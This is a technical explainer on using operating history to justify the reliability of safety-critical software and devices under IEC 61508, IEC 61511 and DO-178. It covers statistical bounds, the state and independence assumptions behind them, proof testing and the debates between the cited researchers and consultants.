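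In their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini call the in-flight record extraordinarily impressive but reply that it is itself statistical evidence. To rely on it for a new aircraft, a regulator would have to show that most earlier systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the guidance was the reason. Their 1993 paper gives a formula for the best case, in which a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far. If the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the next system still has a 1 in 22 chance of missing its target.

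Leaving out a software failure rate can also distort the analysis of the system around it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system in which a program and a mechanical part with a failure rate of 10⁻² back each other up, while a second mechanical part, with a rate of 10⁻⁵, can cause a failure alone. Some analysts enter an implausibly low rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the second part look like the main danger. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times more often than the second part, and the engineers would have spent their effort on the wrong component.

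### The dispute over probabilities for software

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe practitioners they respect who regard such numbers as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Daniels and Tudor make this case in detail. They mainly dispute the assumption that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it succeeds 65,535 times and then is certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then crashes on 29 February 2020.

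Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that both examples break the conditions of the model they are meant to refute. The model applies to separate trials, each with a defined starting state and an outcome that does not depend on earlier trials. If testers reset the memory before each trial, the counter never overflows. In the second example the date is an input, and a record with no 29 February provides no evidence of how the program will handle that date.

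Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but the objection still matters in practice. Somebody has to know that the date affects the program before they can notice that a date is missing from the record. Daniels and Tudor accept the model themselves for some simple programs, such as an interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Their preferred alternative is formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. (Tudor's company sells a tool of this kind, which the paper praises.)

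Giving up probabilities would not settle which development practices are good enough. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that disagreements about this are really about how often systems accepted under each practice will cause accidents, which is a question about probability. They also objected to readers who had used their 1993 paper to defend aviation's approach by arguing that nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway.

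Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software, although other readers had taken it to set one, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The paper does mention 10⁻⁴, but as a limit in British nuclear guidelines. Littlewood and Strigini say the limit depends on the system, on the evidence engineers can collect about it and on what is known about similar systems. A nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control depends on a huge network of interacting programs, so it would be absurd to apply one limit to both.

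The limit also changes as computers get faster and cheaper. The 2011 paper mentions a proposed British reactor whose protection system needed a pfd no higher than 10⁻⁹, which would require 3 × 10⁹ demands without a failure at 95% confidence. If each simulated demand took ten seconds, one computer would need about 950 years, but 1,000 computers would need less than one. Test length may then no longer be the main problem. Littlewood and Strigini point to doubts about the simulator and about the test oracle, which checks whether each answer is correct. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the oracle overlooks a dangerous fault is large compared with 10⁻⁹.

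### Which parts depend on black-box evidence?

Black-box evidence consists of a system's recorded inputs and outputs, with no information about how the system works inside. The life-test table, the t₀/(t₀ + t) formula and the results on growth models all use this kind of evidence, so they would apply equally to a sealed mechanical device.

The argument about several versions extends to a case where the assessor knows something about the system's internal structure, namely that it has three programs and a voter. This knowledge does not shorten the test, because the assessor still needs to know how often the programs fail together, which is just as hard to measure. Knowing the internal structure helps only when it removes the need to observe very rare events.

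Testing every possible input can rule out faults in some small programs. Ashmore describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program whose only inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. To rule out faults this way, testers need a correct specification to check the answers against. They must also know that the output depends only on the current input. Black-box testing cannot establish this, because the program could contain a counter that eventually overflows. For a larger program that only monitors a plant, Ashmore suggests testing every input that should trigger a shutdown, if there are only a few million of them. This would cover missed shutdowns but not false alarms.

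Proof can also cover every input without running the program. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time. Daniels and Tudor consider automated proof practical today. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

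Evidence about faults also changes the prediction for a long life in service. Rushby and colleagues let p be the probability that a program has no faults at all of the dangerous kind, and q the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have such faults. Its chance of surviving n demands is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. If an assessor can justify a p of 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously, whereas under the t₀/(t₀ + t) formula the chance of survival falls towards zero as t grows. The assessor cannot justify the 0.99 from failure-free running alone, because a program with one very rare fault would probably have produced the same record.

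## What else does IEC 61508 require of a proven-in-use claim?

IEC 61508 does not accept a failure-free record on its own, however long. The table of required hours is in Part 7, and Lundteigen explains that only Parts 1 to 4 are mandatory. The other parts are guidance, and engineers can use other suitable methods instead. The binding conditions for a proven-in-use claim are in Part 2, which covers systems and hardware, and Part 3, which covers software.

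### Routes for systematic and random failures

The letter S in Route 1S and Route 2S stands for systematic, and the standard has matching routes for hardware, marked H.

| Route | Failures it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1S | Systematic | Development to the standard |
| 2S | Systematic | Proven in use |
| 3S | Systematic, in existing software only | Later assessment of software that engineers did not develop to the standard |
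| 1H | Random hardware | Redundancy, and the share of failures that are safe or that the system detects |
| 2H | Random hardware | Failure data from users, and a minimum level of redundancy |

The S routes give an element a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how confident an assessor can be that systematic faults in the element will not cause a safety function of the matching SIL to fail. The valve controller could be rated SC 2, while the SIL applies to the whole shutdown function, including the sensor and the valve.

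Route 3S requires access to the software's internal details. Engineers specify what the software must do in its new role, then use the design documents, reviews and tests to show that it does. They must also identify the credible ways it could fail and protect against them. The controller's manufacturer could try this with its own firmware, but a customer who has only the finished unit could not.

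Route 2H is easy to confuse with proven in use because it also relies on field data. It requires failure data from similar applications and environments, and more than 90% confidence that the system meets its target failure rate. At SIL 3, the hardware must also keep working after any single fault. Engineers could use the same service reports to support two claims about the controller. They would count corroded contacts and other breakdowns under Route 2H, and look for failures caused by the firmware or the design under Route 2S.

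### The conditions in clause 7.4.10

Clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 sets the conditions for Route 2S. An element qualifies only if its functionality is clearly restricted and specified. If the valve controller also has a web page for technicians and a data logger, the manufacturer can limit its claim to closing the valve, but must then show that the web page and the logger cannot interfere with that function, for example by disabling them.

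The manufacturer also needs documents showing that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the intended SIL. Even if the service record is perfect, these documents must combine the operating history of a specific configuration with an analysis and tests of the element's suitability for the new job. For the controller, the tests would cover things such as accuracy, response time and behaviour under overload.

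The assessor then compares the old and new conditions of use, which must be the same or sufficiently close. It is difficult to decide how close is close enough. Conditions of use include anything that might trigger a systematic fault, such as the environment, the settings, the connected equipment and the way people operate the element. The record must also show that the element did not exceed the permitted rate of dangerous failures.

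Where conditions differ, the manufacturer must carry out an impact analysis. For example, the earlier plants may have sent the pressure reading to the controller as an electrical current, while the new plant uses a digital network. The firmware that reads the network would then have no operating time. The manufacturer would have to analyse and test that part, and show that a network fault could not stop the controller from closing the valve. The required depth of evidence depends on how complex and novel the element is, and on the systematic capability it needs.

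### The same version, and control of changes

The evidence applies to a specific configuration, so the manufacturer has to know which version was running during each recorded hour. Suppose all 2,000 controllers ran firmware 2.0 in the first year and 2.1 in the second. Only half of the 3.5 × 10⁷ hours count for version 2.1, and with no failures the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour instead of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸. If nobody recorded when each plant installed the update, the manufacturer cannot tell how many hours each version ran.

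Schäbe and Braband likewise conclude that engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after fixing a bug in it. They also mention the railway standard EN 50129, whose 2003 edition recommends documenting even minor changes during the operating period. For SIL 3 and 4, it recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment. A million hours without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The recommendation therefore makes sense only alongside other evidence.

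After an assessor accepts a claim, any change to the element must go through the standard's normal modification procedure. The software must also be under configuration management, meaning that engineers identify every version and authorise and record changes. Guidance from the 61508 Association (2023) applies this requirement to existing software at every SIL. The draft third edition of Part 2, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, adds that where a system needs a particular combination of versions, the modification procedures must ensure that the versions match. A controller with a proven version of the firmware but a new version of the communication library would be a different configuration from the one in the record.

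### Additional rules for software

Part 3 lets engineers reuse existing software in a safety function by any of the three S routes. They also need a safety manual that describes the software precisely enough for someone to assess a function that depends on it. For Route 2S, however, Part 3 only refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, and Part 2 excludes software from its scope.

IEC (2016) published a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, to correct this. It sets proven-in-use requirements for software and limits such claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC publishes a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard.

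IEC 61508 requires a description of the software that covers its previous use and meets the same requirements as a software safety specification under Part 3. This is demanding for a manufacturer that never wrote one. But the standard allows the documentation to be part of the file for the new safety function, so engineers can write some of it later. They can still honestly state what the firmware must do, but they cannot produce records of reviews that never took place.

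According to the specification, hidden internal states can also make software behave differently even when the conditions documented in its history recur exactly. The specification therefore further restricts the use of such software, and states that proven in use can be difficult to demonstrate if the inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. The valve controller has both kinds of input, since it measures a continuously varying pressure and uses a clock to measure how fast that pressure rises.

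Operating history can still support a claim above SIL 2 as additional evidence. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), recommends "confidence in use" arguments wherever possible at SIL 3, to supplement an assessment against Part 3. The guide also reproduces a three-level scale of rigour from the standard, with field trials as an example of the lowest level. That level is the suggested minimum for SIL 1 and 2, while SIL 3 calls for the middle level where available.

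### The third edition

The second edition, published in 2010, is still the latest. IEC registered the final text of the new Part 3 in June 2026 and lists it as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

The main change to proven in use is in Part 3, which incorporates the 2016 specification and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. Manufacturers could then seek this credit for software in the most demanding safety functions, but the statistical requirements would be as hard to meet as before. To reach the 3 × 10⁹ hours in the existing table for SIL 4, the fleet of 2,000 controllers would have to run for about 170 years without a failure. The rewritten Annex D also adds explanations and examples, according to IEC's list of changes to Part 7.

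Clause 7.4.10 seems likely to change less. It stays in the same place in the 2025 draft of Part 2, with a longer title that names Route 2S, and IEC's list of significant changes to that part does not mention it. The draft of Part 3 (IEC, 2025) also has a section on usage history as a source of confidence in support tools, the programs engineers use to build and test safety software.

### Why the numbers alone are not enough

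Ladkin and Littlewood report that assessors know a sizeable number of developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and derive a SIL. They say this generally does not work, because the software or its use does not meet the conditions for using the formulas. They also criticize Annex D for not clearly stating what developers must check and for containing much less than a basic statistics course.

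The formula for demands describes a Bernoulli process, a series of separate trials that each succeed or fail. A coin toss is the usual example. The formula for hours describes the continuous equivalent, a Poisson process. Both depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| The chance of failure stays constant | Operators start to use the controller in a new way |
| Runs are independent | A failure in one run makes a failure in the next more likely |
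| No state carries over between runs | A counter keeps rising from one run to the next |
| Each run starts in a defined state | Memory still contains data from an earlier program |

Every failure must also have been detected. Ladkin and Littlewood want the safety case to document that all these conditions hold. They say they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated to an assessor that software meets its reliability target.

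It also matters which failures go into the formula. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, argues that a statistical assessment of software has to count every failure, because whether a failure is dangerous depends on the system around the software. A valve that stays open for an extra minute might only spoil a batch of product in ordinary process control, but could burst a vessel in the controller's new role. A manufacturer that counted only the failures its earlier customers considered dangerous would leave this failure out.

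Ladkin also criticises Route 1S, the alternative, for which Part 3 recommends development methods for each SIL. He knows of no reliable data linking these methods alone to the failure rate of the finished software. Demanding strict statistics for Route 2S therefore does not show that Route 1S has met the same test.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shows how easily someone could count operating history the wrong way. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments by 2 June 1985, the day before the first overdose. They count each treatment as an hour, which is generous, but the total is still too low for SIL 1, which requires 300,000 failure-free hours. Counting the treatments as demands would be a mistake, because the demand figures are for functions that act no more than about once a year, and each machine treated perhaps 20 patients a day. Someone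 who made that mistake would have had more than the 30,000 failure-free demands that IEC's table lists for SIL 3.

The machine also did not meet the requirement against carrying state over. In one fault, the software used a flag, a stored value, to signal that a safety check was needed, but it added one to the flag each time instead of setting it to a fixed value. Occasionally the flag overflowed to zero, and the software skipped the check. This depended on how many times the software had already increased the flag, so it could not be predicted from the current treatment alone.

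### An operating system with 10⁸ logged hours

Ladkin and Littlewood's main example is the client mentioned earlier, who wants SIL 3 for a real-time operating system, one that has to respond within fixed time limits. Detailed logs of one continuous function show about 10⁸ failure-free hours. Applying the formula directly to these hours gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

The formula treats each hour of operation as independent of the hours before it, but an operating system retains state. It keeps lists of running programs, allocates memory and updates counters, so its current behaviour may depend on something that happened last week. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the only plausible independent unit is a complete run from start-up to shut-down. The input to that run is the entire sequence of data the system received, including the relative timing.

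Suppose every logged run lasted six weeks. The 10⁸ hours then contain about 100,000 runs, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run. Dividing by the 1,008 hours in six weeks gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour again, but the bound now applies only to runs of the same kind and length as those logged.

How long the systems run between restarts can matter a great deal. Suppose the operating system counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which overflows after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days, and the overflow stops the safety function. The logged systems always restarted after 42 days, so none of them reached the overflow. If the new plant restarts its systems once a year, they will all fail in the eighth week after a restart. The 10⁸ logged hours provide no evidence about this fault, and neither would another 10⁸ hours of six-week runs.

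Ladkin and Littlewood go further, arguing that the numbers are valid only if exactly the same set of input sequences occurs in the future, which they consider implausible. An exact sequence of inputs over a whole run will almost never occur twice, so the log covers a tiny part of the possible sequences.

This seems too strong. A sample can represent a group without containing the same individuals, which is why an opinion poll can predict the votes of people who were not surveyed. In Ladkin and Littlewood's own model, failure probability depends on how often each input occurs, so future runs need to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but they need not repeat the same sequences. The client's difficulty is showing that the distribution is the same, and with weeks of interacting inputs in each run, that is hard enough to defeat the claim.

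The paper also questions whether every run starts in the same state. It recounts a second-hand story that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so data from one run can influence the next. Such a mechanism would break the model's requirement for a defined starting state.

### A protection function that resets

A protection function can fit the model much better. Ladkin and Littlewood describe nuclear protection systems that start from a known state, read their inputs for a short time, act if necessary and then reset. The valve controller's shutdown function could work the same way. Each dangerous rise in pressure would be one run lasting a few seconds, and 4,000 demands would be 4,000 separate trials.

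Such software may use memory within a run. To detect a rapid temperature rise, for example, a program has to store several readings and compare them. Ladkin and Littlewood call the program "effectively stateless" if its result depends only on the readings in that run. They extend the term to functions that reset at the end of a regular cycle, counting all the inputs in a cycle as one input.

Engineers have to prove that the software always starts in the defined state, or identify every run that started in another state and leave it out of the statistics. Leaving runs out must not hide failures. Suppose another program passes the pressure readings to the shutdown function and sends corrupted data. If the engineers discard that run because the other program failed, they may also discard a failure of the shutdown function itself. Ladkin and Littlewood allow engineers to keep the run if they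 can reconstruct the data that the function actually received, but caution that the corrected record may then have a different mix of inputs from the one under assessment.

### Schäbe and Braband's reply

Schäbe and Braband think this approach is needlessly restrictive. They trace the problem to urn models, in which each run is like drawing a ball from an urn, noting its colour and putting it back. Few real programs behave this simply. Their model lets the output depend on the entire history of inputs, so software can keep state for as long as it runs.

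Schäbe and Braband reach the same formulas through the limit theorem described earlier. Under that theorem, many rare, independent faults together produce failures that approximately follow a Poisson process, even if the failures from any single fault do not, much as many small, unrelated influences add up to a normal distribution. They cite a similar result that Littlewood published in 1979 for software made of several modules.

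In practice, a proven-in-use claim must meet the requirements for a good statistical sample: similar components in similar environments, with every failure and all operating time recorded. The environment must also affect the component at random and be typical of its intended use, including the changes that normally occur there. The time record must show when a unit was out of service and when its owner stopped using it.

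The Poisson assumptions need only be plausible and approximately true, but Schäbe and Braband treat the sample requirements as necessary and want assessors to ensure that each claim meets them. They would also treat a random-number generator as another random influence on the software, which largely answers the objection about uncleared memory in Linux.

The theorem is weaker for very reliable software, because it relies on adding up many faults that each contribute little. A small shutdown program may have only one dangerous fault, and the assessor then has to show that the inputs triggering it arrive at random. The overflowing millisecond counter does not fail at random, because it fails on every unit after exactly 49.7 days without a restart. Schäbe and Braband could correctly reply that a plant with yearly restarts is not similar to one that restarts every six weeks, but, as with the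 missing 29 February, an assessor would first have to know that restarts matter.

The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests. Ladkin and Littlewood say their rule about state is less severe than it looks, and both papers require complete records and stable conditions. Schäbe and Braband are right that memory does not by itself invalidate the formulas, but the more a program stores about its past, the more of that past an assessor has to compare. For the shutdown function, that may be a few seconds of pressure readings, whereas for the operating system it is everything since start-up. Ladkin and Littlewood require the old and new input distributions to be identical, which nobody could show for an operating system. Schäbe and Braband ask only for similar environments, but give no measure of how similar.

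## How do process plants justify devices by prior use?

Chemical plants and refineries shut down dangerous processes with a safety instrumented system (SIS). A sensor measures a pressure, level or flow, a logic solver determines whether the reading is dangerous, and a final element, usually a valve, carries out the shutdown. In the running example, these are the pressure sensor, the valve controller and the valve on the feed pipe. Until the 1980s, according to Lundteigen, the logic consisted of simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety use, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until particular operating conditions triggered it.

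IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. Its second edition dates from 2016, and IEC (2017) reissued it with an amendment. Under clause 11.5, a device must comply with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, or the plant must justify it by prior use. The clause joins the two options with "and/or", so a plant can also use both.

### Why the plant operator makes the claim

IEC 61511 is for plant operators and the companies that build systems for them. Its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, excludes manufacturers who want to claim that their devices are suitable for a safety instrumented system (SIS), and refers them to IEC 61508. This makes sense because the operator holds the maintenance records, which can show, for example, how often a valve stuck in a particular fluid.

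Ed Marszal, who is president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on the standard since 1994, describes a plant in Ohio that had no such records. It pumped chemicals that decompose faster as they get hotter, and a pump running against a closed outlet could heat them until they exploded. A low-flow shutdown protected against this. The plant wanted to fit a new type of flow switch that it had never used, from a maker that had never heard of IEC 61508. The maker said that customers with similar processes were satisfied, but Marszal rejected this because a seller has an obvious reason to say so. He would have considered experience from a sister plant or a neighbour with the same application. Without that, he advised using the switch as an indicator or alarm for a couple of years and collecting data.

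The 61508 Association says an operator needs, at minimum, a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of hours in use and firmware revisions, and proof that somebody regularly updates and reviews the data.

### What counts as evidence

Clause 11.5.3 requires four kinds of evidence. The list is almost the same in the first edition, by IEC (2003), and in the 2016 edition, which Marszal explains clause by clause:

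- **The manufacturer's quality and configuration management.** The operator needs good reason to expect that the next unit it buys will match the ones it already has.
- **Identification of the device.** Good experience with a company's float-type level gauge is no evidence about the same company's radar gauge.
- **Performance in similar operating environments.** A transmitter that works well in clean natural gas may not work in dirty refinery gas.
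- **The volume of operating experience.** Neither edition sets a minimum number of devices or years.

The 2016 edition also requires the operator to record the revision of each device and to control changes. If the manufacturer alters the device, the operator must assess whether the earlier evidence still applies.

Experience in ordinary process control also counts. According to a note in the standard, field devices (the plant's sensors and valves) usually behave identically in safety and non-safety applications. This makes prior use much more practical, but the note fits sensors better than valves. A pressure transmitter measures continuously in either role. A control valve moves constantly, whereas a shutdown valve may stand open for a year and seize in the meantime. According to another note in the same edition, failure rates can differ between a valve that moves often and one that stands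 still. Ten years of control duty are therefore weak evidence that a valve will close after a year without moving.

Prior use could also reduce the amount of equipment needed under the 2003 edition. A SIL 2 function normally needed sensors and valves that could tolerate one fault, for example two shutdown valves in series. A single valve was enough if the operator had selected the hardware by prior use and users could adjust only protected process settings, such as the measuring range.

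### Where prior use stops being acceptable

The requirements become stricter as users gain more control over a device's program:

| Device | Example | Highest SIL by prior use | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program: users change only settings | Smart pressure transmitter | SIL 3 | Review of settings; an assessment at SIL 3 |
| Limited-variability language: users write programs from a restricted set of functions | Ordinary industrial controller | SIL 2 | Protection against known failure modes; a formal assessment at SIL 2 |
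| Full-variability language: users can program almost anything | Controller programmed in a general-purpose language | None | Compliance with IEC 61508 |

These limits are the same in the official 2003 text and in the 2016 clauses that Marszal discusses in a second Kenexis podcast. The 2003 edition also excluded prior use at SIL 4 for every device. The general clause in the 2016 edition no longer names particular SILs, but its rules for fixed-program devices still cover them only up to SIL 3.

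The valve controller has fixed firmware, so an operator could in principle justify it by prior use up to SIL 3. Its manufacturer, working to IEC 61508, could claim only SIL 2 for the firmware under the 2016 technical specification. The operator would have to identify every setting that could affect safety and confirm that each value is appropriate, including any left at the factory default. For SIL 3, it would also need an assessment showing that dangerous hardware and software failures are unlikely enough.

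An ordinary programmable controller requires much more work, even at SIL 1. Engineers list the ways each part can fail dangerously and then add protection against those failures. Marszal describes three measures they nearly always need. The first protects against a frozen processor, which leaves every output where it was. The program sends a pulse to an external timer on each cycle, and the timer cuts power to the field devices when the pulses stop. To detect a stuck input, engineers wire each sensor to two channels and compare them. To detect a stuck output, they wire it back to an input and check that the output changed when it should have.

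At SIL 2, a formal assessment must cover eleven further points, such as whether the program's steps run in the right order and whether the system detects deliberately inserted faults. Marszal thinks 99% of control engineers could not do the fault-insertion tests, which require knowledge of the circuit boards. He carried out such an assessment for an operator with many offshore platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, for whom replacing the controllers would have cost even more than the assessment. For a new plant, he thinks buying a controller designed for safety is far cheaper.

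Another of the eleven points is that the system uses no artificial intelligence and does not reconfigure itself while running. Marszal expects the IEC committees to replace this ban with a set of requirements in the next decade or so.

Under IEC 61511, controllers programmed in a full-variability language must comply with IEC 61508 at every SIL, but compliance doesn't require certification. BIC Magazine's *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (2017) is therefore not quite right when it states that IEC 61511 requires safety-certified controllers only at SIL 3. Marszal stresses that the standard never requires a third-party certificate. Operators ask for one because they don't trust manufacturers' own statements.

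### Why proof tests provide most of the evidence

A shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing, so plants carry out proof tests. At fixed intervals, technicians trigger all or part of the safety function and repair anything that does not work. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of an undetected dangerous failure grows until a test reveals it.

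Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ and technicians test the valve at intervals of τ. A failure then stays hidden for half an interval on average, so when λτ is small,

average pfd ≈ λτ / 2

A valve with one dangerous failure per 100 years and an annual test has an average pfd of 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If technicians test it only every four years, the pfd rises to 0.02, in the SIL 1 band.

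Proof tests are also far more frequent than real demands. In a plant with 50 identical shutdown valves, each of which has to act about once in ten years, the valves would face about 50 demands in ten years but 500 annual tests. If no valve ever fails, the demands alone give a 95% upper bound on the pfd of about 0.06. The tests cover 500 valve-years, so the bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.006 per year, and the bound on the average pfd is 0.003. The plant would need 1,000 demands without a failure, or about 200 years of operation, to support that figure from demands alone.

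All this assumes that each test finds every dangerous failure, and HSE has observed that some tests do not. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Technicians may be unable to test other parts in the normal way while the process is running, or without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic materials. Some kinds of failure have no direct test, and some test methods are inadequate. For example, a valve that must close within 15 seconds will pass a test that records only whether it closed, even if it took a minute.

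Missed failures can matter more than the ones that the tests find. Take the valve with one dangerous failure per 100 years again, and suppose the annual test cannot reveal a fifth of its dangerous failures. If the valve stays in place for 15 years, these failures accumulate the whole time. The average pfd is then

0.8 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 15/2 = 0.004 + 0.015 = 0.019

This is almost four times the value for a complete test, and the valve has dropped from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

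A proof test also repeats much the same conditions each time. It can expose a weakness in a valve's design, such as a seal that swells in the process fluid, because several valves will fail their tests. It is unlikely to expose a controller firmware fault triggered by an unusual pressure reading, unless technicians simulate that reading. Real demands are few, but they involve real pressures and flows, so they are worth recording separately.

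### Approved-device lists and shared data

Operators usually record their experience with field devices in a list of equipment approved for their plants. Notes in both editions of IEC 61511 allow this list to support a prior-use claim if the operator updates and monitors it regularly, adds devices only after enough experience, and removes those that perform badly. The list must also state the process conditions where relevant. For example, a valve might be listed for clean gas but not for acid.

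A list like this can help show that a device is suitable, but it cannot provide a failure rate, because an operator can add a device without tracking how many units ran, for how long, or how often they failed. To calculate a failure rate, plants need data in a consistent form. HSE refers them to ISO 14224, a standard for collecting and exchanging reliability and maintenance data in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Companies that follow it can combine their records. The best-known example is OREDA, a database in which oil and gas companies share equipment failure data.

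Norwegian companies also use industry data to set safety requirements. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) gives minimum SILs for common safety functions, based on the pfd that typical designs can achieve according to industry experience. An operator can use these instead of working out the SIL from a risk analysis if its system meets the guideline's assumptions. The association still requires a risk assessment of the whole facility, because a SIL that similar systems have achieved may not be enough to make a particular plant safe.

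According to the notes to the 2016 edition, a prior-use evaluation is mainly meant to show that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough for the required SIL. The same data can also help calculate hardware failure rates, but this typically takes much more experience. The two uses need different details. An operator needs to know what acid did to a valve to show that the valve is suitable for acid service. Estimating its failure rate requires complete counts of units, years and failures.

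Marszal disagrees with the note about the amount of experience. He suggests that the operator should have at least as many device-years of experience as the mean time to dangerous failure in its calculations, a shortcut he says is not in any standard. To claim a mean time of 100 years, it could run ten devices for ten years or 100 devices for one.

One hundred device-years is reasonable as a minimum, but it provides little statistical confidence. Even with no failures, it supports a mean time to failure of only about 33 years at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 100 years would take about 300 device-years without a failure. Observing 100 devices for one year would also reveal very little about corrosion or wear in later years. Another note in the standard recommends a sufficient number of devices in several installations, with enough operating time to reveal early failures.

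### Criticism of prior-use files

Operators often have much less evidence than the standard calls for. Rockwell Automation's *Must devices be certified for use in safety instrumented systems* reports that many end users admit they lack the documents to fully justify prior use. exida's *What is prior use justification* adds that operators collect and classify failures inconsistently, and that a manufacturer may have changed or replaced a device before an operator has enough data on it. Even a plant with 50 identical transmitters would need six years to collect 300 device-years. Scharpf and Goble's *Proven in prior use* (2008) had already warned operators to choose prior-use justification only if they could accept the responsibility and had the right tools and procedures.

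These critics have a commercial interest, since exida sells certification and Rockwell Automation sells certified devices. They also demand more than the standard does. exida wants a record without any dangerous failures, and Rockwell wants statistically significant failure rates. The notes to the 2016 edition require only that dangerous systematic faults be rare enough, and they cover failure rates separately. A device with a claimed mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years would average ten such failures in 1,000 device-years, so ten failures would be no reason to reject it.

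Defenders of prior use reply that certification also has gaps. BIC Magazine argues that manufacturers sell a lot of certified equipment with a SIL at least one level higher than the installation can achieve. Marszal points out that the failure rates in certification reports leave out the connection between the device and the process. He describes a refinery that replaced its old level sensors, which failed often but in familiar ways, with certified ones. Dirt from the process caked over the new sensors, and operators noticed only because the usually noisy readings had become flat. The refinery had to shut down completely to clean them, and it eventually went back to the old type.

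Marszal has a financial interest too, because Kenexis sells consulting and software for these assessments. His example is good evidence that a certificate cannot replace experience with the process, but it doesn't address the complaint that many operators have poor records. Operators with poor records may still be able to judge whether a sensor will clog, but they have little basis for judging its firmware, so a certified device that they have some experience using at their own site would often be the better choice.

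Marszal and the critics also disagree about paperwork. Marszal thinks it is a good idea for an operator to write up its case in advance, but not a requirement, because the clause requires only that evidence "shall be available". This seems too lenient. Siemens (2022) describes prior use under the 2016 edition as a documented assessment of the device. If the evidence is mainly in the memories of a few technicians, an assessor cannot check it, and the plant may lose it when they leave.

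## When does service history count for airborne software?

In aviation, an applicant who wants credit for past operation should propose it in a written plan and get the certification authority's agreement. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published the current guidance on airborne software, DO-178C, in 2011. Most of the published advice on service history refers to the previous version, DO-178B.

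### Software levels and alternative methods

A safety assessment of the aircraft first establishes how serious a failure of each function could be. The answer determines the software level and the number of objectives that the applicant must satisfy:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
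| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

One objective is that the source code complies with the design. The largest step is from level D to level C, where the applicant must start to show that the detailed design and source code are correct.

Section 12.3 of DO-178C allows product service history as an alternative method of satisfying objectives. As Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) explain in *Software Service History Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the applicant must still show that the alternative method meets the objectives, so a good record doesn't exempt software from DO-178C. The applicant offers the record as evidence for particular objectives and often needs other alternative methods for the rest. The applicant makes this case in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and coordinates the plan with the local FAA certification office.

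DO-178B defines product service history as a continuous period in which the software runs in a known environment and successive failures are recorded. The period has to be continuous so that an applicant cannot leave out months when the software ran badly or did not run.

### The conditions

A companion volume, *Software Service History Report* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), goes through the 11 statements in DO-178B about when a history is acceptable.

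The supplier must have kept the software under configuration control throughout the service period. Ferrell and Ferrell consider this condition unavoidable. As under IEC 61508, the hours and problem reports must belong to a known version, which is hard to establish when some users install a patch and others do not.

Problem reporting must have been effective, which means that users reported problems and the supplier kept the reports in a retrievable form. An assessor can check whether the reports are complete by comparing them with the number of service calls and warranty claims. If they look incomplete, the applicant can still search them for dangerous faults but should not use them to claim certification credit.

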